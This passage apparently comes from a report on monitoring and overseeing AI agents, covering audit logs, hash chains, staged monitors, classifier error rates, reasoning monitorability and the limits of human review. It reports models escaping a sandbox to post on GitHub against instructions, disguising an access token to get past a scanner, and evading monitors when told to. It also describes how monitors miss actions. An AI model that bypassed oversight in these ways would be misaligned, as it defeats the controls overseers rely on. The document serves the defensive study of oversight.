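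| Inputs | The three quotes exactly as they arrived | Allows a search for hidden instructions or a misread price |
| Tool call | Place order: 400 bearings, $4,600, supplier B | Gives the exact request |
| Checks | Spending rule: passed. Monitor: held, same part ordered on 13 May | Shows which safeguards worked |
| Approval | Purchasing manager, 10:58:31; her screen showed only the new order | Shows what she could have noticed |
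| Result | Accepted, with the supplier's reference number | Connects the entry to the supplier's own log |

If the firm logged only the tool call and the result, the order would look valid in the log. The trigger shows that the cause was a database that didn't count bearings already on their way. The approval field shows that the manager never saw yesterday's order, which matters if someone later wants to blame her. That field also contains information about an employee, so the firm can't handle it as freely as a stock reading.

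Chan and colleagues write that logs can range from summaries and occasional samples to a full record of everything an agent does, and suggest that regulators might demand the full record in high-risk settings. The pump maker could log every order in full and summarize stock readings daily. Agents with long-term memory need extra care, because a note saved in March may explain an order in May. If a new agent takes over a retired agent's memory, investigators may have to read both agents' logs as one continuous record.

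The firm should keep its own copy of these records, because the host may not keep them long enough. Some hosts promise business customers not to store their inputs and outputs, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google kept logs for 72 hours under its version of this promise. The firm may not notice a duplicate order until the invoice arrives a month later.

### A shared format

One firm's log often holds only part of the evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Several companies hold pieces of the record and don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common log format that covers which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start.

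OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many firms already use to monitor ordinary software, has drafted conventions for AI agents. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end time. Spans from the same job share an identifier, and each one points to the span that started it. The stock reading, the three requests for quotes and the order would form a single tree, even if sub-agents made the requests. The conventions for agents add standard names for details such as the model and the tool. A common format makes records easier to combine, though companies still have to agree to share them.

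### How a hash chain reveals changes

Under NIST's design tenets, the agent should not be able to alter the log, and the log should reveal tampering. Access controls can prevent the agent from changing the log. The firm can detect changes that somebody makes anyway by using a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it.

The logging software computes a code for every entry from two things, the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, the code is

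*c*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *c*ₙ₋₁).

If someone edits entry 3,118 to remove the monitor's warning, the edited text will produce a different code from the stored one. If they replace the stored code too, entry 3,119's code will no longer match, because it depends on the original code. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find where the codes stop matching.

A culprit who controls the whole log could alter an entry, recompute every later code, and leave a chain that looks intact. The firm can guard against this by sending the newest code to its auditor every hour. If the culprit then changed earlier entries, the recomputed code would not match the auditor's copy. The auditor could also use that copy to detect entries deleted from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a valid chain.

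These measures don't ensure that the log is accurate or complete. The chain preserves any false statement the software records, and it shows no break where an action was never logged.

### The agent's account and the receiver's log

The records in the supplier's ordering system are better evidence of what the agent ordered than the agent's own account. They show which request arrived and whether it took effect, and the agent can't edit them. An agent might report that it has cancelled an order when the cancellation timed out.

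*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident that illustrates the difference. In an internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the test's public instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and then posted its results to GitHub. GitHub had a record of the post regardless of what the model told its users.

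The supplier's log also doesn't show why the agent ordered more bearings, and in a dispute the supplier has a stake in which version of events is believed. Two matching logs are stronger evidence than either alone. The pump maker's entry should contain the supplier's reference number, and the supplier's should contain the agent's ID and a copy of its mandate. Investigators can then start with any order that appears in only one log.

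### From fixed rules to a human reviewer

Monitors usually work in stages because a firm can't afford to examine every action closely. Cheap checks screen every action and pass the doubtful ones to more expensive checks.

The pump maker's ordering system would first apply fixed rules, rejecting any order above $5,000 that lacks the manager's signature and holding any order for a part already on its way. A small classifier, a model trained to sort cases into categories, could then flag unusual prices or suppliers. A stronger AI model would read the quotes and emails behind each flagged order, and the manager would decide the remaining cases.

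Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and describes a working system in which software makes most of the decisions instead.

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the user's project folder, where version control lets the user review them.
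2. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to a classifier that runs on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons through the case in writing.
4. If the second look confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the job.
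5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program stops.

A sub-agent treats its parent agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a monitor that looked only at the sub-agent would classify every task as authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task when the parent hands it over, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It then checks the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the parent. A separate filter scans incoming web pages and files for prompt injection and warns the agent about suspicious text.

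OpenAI described its multistage system in August 2026. The first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. Only a company that runs the model can inspect its internal activity, so the pump maker would have to rely on its host for the first stage.

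OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That is probably soon enough to cancel an order for bearings, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, as in auto mode. Monitors also miss misconduct in activity they don't examine, and OpenAI's earlier monitors did not cover every run in which a model used tools. If a monitor examines 60 percent of activity and catches 90 percent of the misconduct there, it may catch only about 54 percent of all misconduct.

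### Why most alerts are false

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones would flag 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

| Stage | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
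|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 of 999,990 | 0.9% |
| Second check, on flagged actions only | About 8 | About 10 | About 45% |

The second check in the table also catches 90 percent of harmful actions but has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Although it is ten times as likely as the first to flag a harmless action, it removes nearly all the false alerts because only about 1,000 harmless actions reach it. If a person needs five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes 84 hours with the first check alone and about an hour and a half with both.

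This result holds only if the two monitors err independently. Suppose both treat every bulk deletion as sabotage, and half of the first monitor's false alerts concern routine clean-ups. The second monitor would then repeat about 500 false alerts instead of 10. The company needs to know how often the second monitor errs on the cases the first got wrong, which a test on ordinary actions won't show.

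In a staged system, the second monitor never receives harmful actions that the first monitor missed. The company could run the second monitor on some unflagged actions to look for these, but this won't help much if the monitors aren't independent and overlook the same things.

A small firm has fewer false alerts to review. If the pump maker's agents take 200 actions a day, the first monitor will raise about one false alert every five days, which the manager can easily handle herself.

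### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode's classifier. The company ran these tests itself.

| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

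The second check removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the quick check caught. Quoting only the quick check's 6.6 percent miss rate would make the system look much safer than it is. Anthropic measured the two checks together, so its final figures already include any errors they share.

With a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one wrongful block if errors occur at random. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent continue after a block, so a false alarm usually requires only one retry.

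The 17 percent miss rate is more worrying and less certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

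Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer results. The company paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work in an artificial coding environment, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89 percent of these commands, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. However, the testers weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic also published no new false-positive rate, which matters because a classifier can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall.

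Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The lower rate supports auto mode, but users chose their own settings, and those who approve actions by hand may do different kinds of work.

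Outside testers have provided some further evidence, though Anthropic arranged the testing and published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes did more than help the classifier catch the examples used to improve it.

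A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent without extra safeguards, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. A monitor's effect is easier to see in OpenAI's competing product, Codex, where attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access and 5.83 percent when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

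BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a much less favourable figure in its second-hand account of a stress test. The testers built 128 scenarios around tasks such as deleting old branches of code and cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81 percent. The published figures imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier because a fixed rule had already allowed them. An AI model did much of the labelling, and the scenarios don't represent ordinary use, so the 81 percent deserves little weight as an estimate. The test does show that a miss rate can depend heavily on the choice of test cases, and that a classifier can't catch dangerous actions that a fixed rule has already allowed.

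### Single actions and whole sequences

Some misconduct becomes clear only when a monitor reviews many actions together. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that was supposed to solve a problem but tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token. The model then disguised the token from the scanner and wrote that it was working around the block. A monitor that reviewed these steps one at a time could have approved every one.

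OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether work should continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity.

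This evidence is promising but limited. OpenAI gave no detection or false-positive rates, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. One miss rated "low-severity" was a command to shut down every process the model could reach on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

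Checking a sequence doesn't always require AI. The purchasing agent's daily limit is a simple sequence check because it counts all the day's orders together. An AI monitor is more useful when the pattern is harder to write as a rule, such as when an agent keeps asking for quotes until one supplier's rival drops out. Sequence monitoring can detect misconduct too late, since the early steps have already happened by the time the pattern emerges. One firm's monitor also can't detect collusion that shows up only across many firms.

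### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal problems that aren't visible in the action itself. For example, an order to an approved supplier may look normal, but the agent's reasoning may show that the supplier's quote contained an instruction to ignore cheaper offers.

Auto mode's classifier judges the user's requests and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's written text from it because the agent might talk it into a bad decision with a claim such as "the user already approved this". Anthropic regards this as a complement to reading the agent's reasoning. Checking actions can stop a harmful command even if the agent never wrote down a bad motive, but it can miss a bad motive behind a harmless-looking command, which reading the reasoning can reveal.

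OpenAI compared these sources of evidence when it released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one model performed a task and a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor, answering questions about what the first had done. In some tests, the monitor had to work out whether a planted hint had changed the first model's answer. The monitor received either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answers alone, or all three.

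The score is the share of true cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor with rates of 90 and 80 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that could see only its actions.

Astra's reasoning, however, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write out less of its reasoning, sometimes none, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but remained in some tests, including one on destructive actions. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers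 tell it to.

The same document includes a limited outside check by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve half of the competition mathematics problems at a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. If a model can do more work without writing it down, a monitor has less to read. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

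AISI also noticed that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's customers may have access only to these summaries, so those who planned to monitor them would often have nothing to read.

These findings make another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better conduct, and its other tests support that interpretation, but the monitor could also have raised fewer flags because it missed more of Astra's misconduct. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would need to know how much misconduct the monitor missed for each model.

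Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model can repeat internal computation instead of writing out more steps. Several outside safety researchers were more worried about future models. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. It seems unwise for a firm that buys agents to rely on readable reasoning as its main safeguard, because the next model may provide less of it, which the firm can't control.

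### Do AI monitors share the agents' blind spots?

An AI monitor may misunderstand a situation in the same way as the agent it watches, especially if both run on similar models. Auto mode's misses fit this concern, because in most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. When a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, both the agent and the classifier read too much into the request, which did not necessarily give permission to overwrite the project's history.

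That alone doesn't prove a shared blind spot, since a person or another company's model might have made the same mistake. Anthropic published no such comparison for the 52 cases. Its other experiments suggest that the classifier's performance depends on what information it receives. The classifier was worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

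More information can help a monitor if it comes from a source other than the agent. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private. These facts came from the systems involved, so they did not depend on the agent's interpretation. The pump maker can do the same by giving its monitor the list of open orders from the purchasing database. The monitor would then detect the duplicate order even if the agent reported that stock was low.

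Good logs can also reduce how much a monitor has to infer. In one of OpenAI's tests, the monitor missed two cases because long reasoning led to errors about, among other things, whether approval came before the agent ran its code. Ordinary software can check the order by comparing two timestamps. For cases that require judgement, a monitor from a different developer might make different mistakes, but the firm would have to show its confidential records to a second company. The firm should also test both monitors on the same cases to see whether their mistakes differ, since models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text.

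### What monitoring costs

Computing is the most visible expense of monitoring. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers and describes the computing cost as significant. Staged checks can greatly reduce it. Suppose a quick check uses one unit of computing per action and a thorough check uses 100. Running the thorough check on a million actions would use 100 million units. Running the quick check on all of them, and the thorough check only on the 1,009 it flags, would use about 1.1 million.

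Srikumar and Nguyen report a saving of this kind. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's answers for policy violations, once added 23 percent to the cost of running the model. A light check on all traffic, with closer analysis of the risky part, cut this to about 1 percent. Judging an agent's conduct over several hours is harder, so its cost may not fall as far. Auto mode's classifier uses a little extra computing for each tool call. Anthropic no longer charges for this computing on its individual and team plans.

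Storing and reviewing records of agents' actions also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not afford to keep and process every model call and reasoning step, and that reviewing a flagged credit check requires someone who understands lending. They advise firms to base monitoring on risk instead of engineering budget, so an agent that summarises meetings would get less attention than one that checks loan applications.

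Random sampling alone is a poor substitute. Network engineers often log one data packet in a thousand, which works well for measuring common traffic. If the large company with 10 harmful actions in a million sampled its agents' actions at that rate, it would record a harmful one about once every 100 days.

Sampling by risk can do much better. Suppose payments, deletions and messages to outsiders make up 2 percent of the company's actions but account for 8 of the 10 harmful ones. By examining all 20,000 of these and a random 1 percent of the rest, the company would check about 3 percent of its actions, including roughly 80 percent of the harmful ones. However, somebody has to guess correctly where the harm will occur. The small random sample helps test that guess, because repeated problems in a supposedly safe category show that it belongs in a higher-risk tier.

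Some security specialists would rather spend the money on restricting agents than on watching them. That is sound advice for the pump maker's most predictable risks, because a spending limit costs almost nothing and raises no false alarms about honest reasoning. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions only prevent failures that someone foresaw. Nobody at the pump maker foresaw that the stock database would leave out goods in transit. The purchasing manager might find the next such mistake before a supplier calls about it if she read five randomly chosen orders a week, along with the stock readings and quotes behind them.

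## What human supervisors can and cannot check

Reading five orders a week will help the purchasing manager only if she can recognise a bad one. In experiments, people checking an agent's work missed about half of its mistakes, often while feeling confident. But checking finished work is only one part of supervising an agent, and a supervisor's time may be better spent on other parts.

### Four kinds of oversight work

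For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers asked how the developers kept their agents under control before, during and after a run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work.

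Prior control means setting limits before handing over a task. Developers kept a file of standing instructions for the agent, or listed things it must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little real control over how the agent worked.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned not to skip this step because the agent, left alone, would make an important technical decision, lose track of it within hours and decide differently in another part of the project. It is hard to know how much to spell out, because people rarely notice their own assumptions.

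Real-time monitoring means watching the agent as it works and stepping in when necessary. The developers seldom did it, perhaps because they had already split their tasks into pieces an agent could finish quickly. Stepping in didn't work very well. One developer couldn't correct an agent after it had gone wrong, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of the conversation was about reviewing agents' code after it was written. Developers found this code harder to check than their own because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed something else.

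They coped by taking shortcuts. They judged the plan instead of the work, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given the volume of code. But none of the shortcuts would have revealed the pump maker's duplicate order. The agent followed its plan exactly, which was to read the stock level, compare three quotes and take the cheapest.

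Interviews like these can show what kinds of work exist, but not how often each kind prevents a mistake. The developers were also experienced, worked mostly at wealthy companies and delegated small tasks. The findings may not apply to work that can't be checked with a test suite, such as a purchasing manager's order for bearings.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can measure how often supervisors catch errors only by planting errors and counting how many are found. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong and visibly failing the automatic checks in two, and wrong but passing the checks in the other two. The instructions had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

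Participants found and fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, in 30 they understood what it meant, and in 26 they fixed the code. They fixed two more defects by other routes. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

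The purchasing manager has a similar problem with the duplicate order. She can check the price, the supplier and the arithmetic, and all three will be correct. She can find the mistake only by checking the list of open orders, so a thorough review of the other details would make her more confident in the order without helping her see that it is a duplicate.

The overall catch rate was 39 percent, but rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. They also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the study's tasks.

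A better display might help people find what they need to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a web-browsing agent that answers research questions. The new display listed each question's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and showed the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged answers with this display and with the ordinary record of the agent's steps.

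With the new display, overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). These differences are uncertain because there were only 12 participants, but they give no reason to expect a clearer summary alone to make reviewers more accurate.

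An earlier study by the same team suggests why. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. When the display was a flowchart of the process, participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong, compared with 65 percent when it listed requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

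### Why attention fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare moment when she has to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the research since then and argues that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

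Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A related problem is anchoring, where people who see the agent's recommendation before forming their own view tend to agree with it. An approval screen encourages both, because the supervisor sees a finished decision and chooses only whether to go ahead.

Rare errors make it hard to stay alert. If 0.2 percent of orders contain a serious mistake and the manager reviews 20 a day, she will meet one about every 25 working days. The hundreds of checks in between find nothing serious, which teaches her that checking is unnecessary. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar decline within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the latter situation, so the speed of the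 decline is uncertain. Errors were also far more common in the experiment than they would be at work, which probably helped participants, though one admitted to checking less because nothing was at stake.

Frequent permission requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Claude Code's users accept 93 percent of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence of fatigue because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept most of them too.

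The evidence on lost skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but that task is quite different from supervising a purchasing agent. The programming experiment gives a more useful hint. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers). Still, if people need knowledge of the underlying work to catch errors, a firm that leaves all its purchasing to an agent will eventually have nobody who can check the agent's work.

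Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, simplified summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how strong the effect is in agents.

### What users do with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of real interactions rather than hour-long experiments in which people do unfamiliar tasks. The data come from Claude Code and from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models.

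New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

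Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the figures don't establish it, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input. The reasons for interrupting are also mostly mundane. In 32 percent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

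The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions are useful, but a firm can't rely on them to catch every kind of error. The pump maker's agent, for example, had no reason to doubt the stock reading behind its duplicate order.

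People took some part in 87 percent of the actions that customers' own agents performed on very simple tasks, but only 67 percent on complex ones. About 0.8 percent of all actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower than 87 and 67 percent.

### How many agents one person can supervise

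Suppose each agent raises four questions an hour and each question takes three minutes to answer. One agent then uses 12 minutes of a supervisor's hour, and five agents use all of it.

In practice she'll struggle before the fifth, because questions don't arrive at regular intervals. The table is based on the assumption that questions arrive at random and that agents do other work while they wait.

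| Agents | Questions per hour | Minutes spent answering | Average wait before she starts on a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | Under half a minute |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | About 2 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | Keeps growing |

With four agents, she has 12 minutes an hour, in fragments, for the rest of her job. If she needs an extra minute per question to remember what the agent was doing, even four agents are too many, because 16 questions at four minutes each take 64 minutes. She will then either let questions pile up or answer them faster. In the experiments, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, which suggests that she would miss more defects if she answered faster.

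Supervising several agents also seems to be tiring in itself. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp et al., 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers. Brain fry is mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. Among workers who used AI, 14 percent had experienced it, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, according to *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026). ITPro gives rates of 26 percent in marketing, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent among managers.

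Bedard and colleagues link this fatigue to more errors and a stronger wish to quit. But the workers reported their own fatigue, and its definition combines heavy use of AI with heavy oversight of it, so the survey can't establish how much of the fatigue comes from supervision. The survey gives firms a reason to limit the number of agents per person, but it doesn't show what the limit should be.

### When a review pays for itself

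A review is worth doing, in money terms, when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that an action contains a serious error, *d* the chance that the review catches it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose 0.2 percent of orders contain a serious error, the manager catches half of them, and each would cost $5,000. The expected saving is 0.002 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $5 per review. Three minutes of her time cost $3 if she costs the firm $60 an hour, so the firm gains $2.

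Only *d* is hard to estimate, and firms tend to assume it is close to 100 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the review breaks even when she catches 30 percent of errors. The measured rates below come from programming tasks, so they only indicate how widely *d* can vary.

| Share of errors caught | Origin of the figure | Expected saving | Gain after the $3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The assumption above | $5.00 | $2.00 |
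| 39% | All silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | $3.90 | $0.90 |
| 13.6% | Dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused | $1.36 | –$1.64 |
| 9% | Silent defects that followed a correct task | $0.90 | –$2.10 |

A higher volume of orders can turn the gain into a loss. With 20 orders a day, the manager spends an hour on review and saves the firm $40 after costs. With 160 orders, review fills an eight-hour day. If fatigue lowers her catch rate to 20 percent, each review saves $2 on average but costs $3, so the firm loses $160 a day even though she reviews eight times as many orders. Spending only one minute on each order would cut the cost to $1 per review and save money if she caught more than 10 percent of the errors, but she may not catch that many in so little time.

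Reviewing fewer orders is better. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the 160 orders contain half the serious errors, so 1 percent of those 16 have one. At a catch rate of 50 percent, reviewing one of these orders saves $25 on average, and reviewing all 16 takes 48 minutes. Reviewing one of the other 144 saves only about $2.78 on average, even if she stays fully alert, so checking them all would lose money.

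The formula leaves some things out. Catching an error can be worth more than the $5,000 it saves directly if it leads the firm to repair the stock database. A needless rejection may leave the warehouse without bearings. The error rate should count only mistakes that get past the automated filters. Most importantly, *L* has no sensible dollar value when the mistake could injure someone, and a cheap, half-effective review may then be well worth having.

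### Deciding what reaches a person

Escalation works best when the firm chooses in advance which decisions go to a person. The pump maker already does this for orders above $5,000 and for parts already on their way. It could add first orders from new suppliers and prices more than 15 percent above the last price paid. These conditions don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

The message matters as much as the trigger. It should go to someone who knows the parts and show her the evidence that could prove the order wrong and what will happen if she approves it. If she doesn't answer within an hour, the message should go to her deputy while the order stays on hold, since silence should never count as approval. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions. Showing a week of bearing orders on one screen would make the duplicate obvious.

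They also propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. The manager could write down how many bearings she expects to need this month before opening the order. This takes extra effort, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that require it.

Some designs have been through experiments with agents, while others rest on experience in different fields.

| Design | Evidence with agents | Experience elsewhere | Main weakness |
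|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate for irreversible actions | Common in products; Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands | Doctors learn to ignore frequent prescription warnings | Reviewers stop reading if requests are frequent |
| Close review of a random sample | Not tested in the studies above | Auditing and factory inspection | Often finds the error after the loss |
| Seeded test errors | Catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after feedback on planted defects | Airport screeners see fake weapons in X-ray images | Staff may learn to recognise the fakes |
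| Plain-language preview | A similar summary of finished work made reviewers faster but caught no more errors | Not needed | False confidence |
| Rotation and breaks | Not tested in the studies above | Air traffic control | The next person lacks context |
| Limit on agents per person | Survey evidence on fatigue only | Air traffic control divides busy airspace among more controllers | The right number depends on the task |

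Mitchell and colleagues recommend most of these measures but do not test them. Air traffic controllers also have long training and fairly uniform tasks, unlike purchasing managers, so a firm that copies the controllers' breaks may not get the same results.

Seeded errors measure *d* directly. The pump maker could plant 30 false orders over a few months and have the ordering system stop any that she approves. If she catches 12, her catch rate is about 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 25 to 58 percent. That is imprecise, but far better than a guess. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so they should include duplicates and misleading quotes as well as absurd prices. They might also keep her alert, since mistakes would no longer be rare. But if the firm punishes misses, staff will reject anything doubtful, and the score will stop measuring judgement.

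### Should a person approve every consequential decision?

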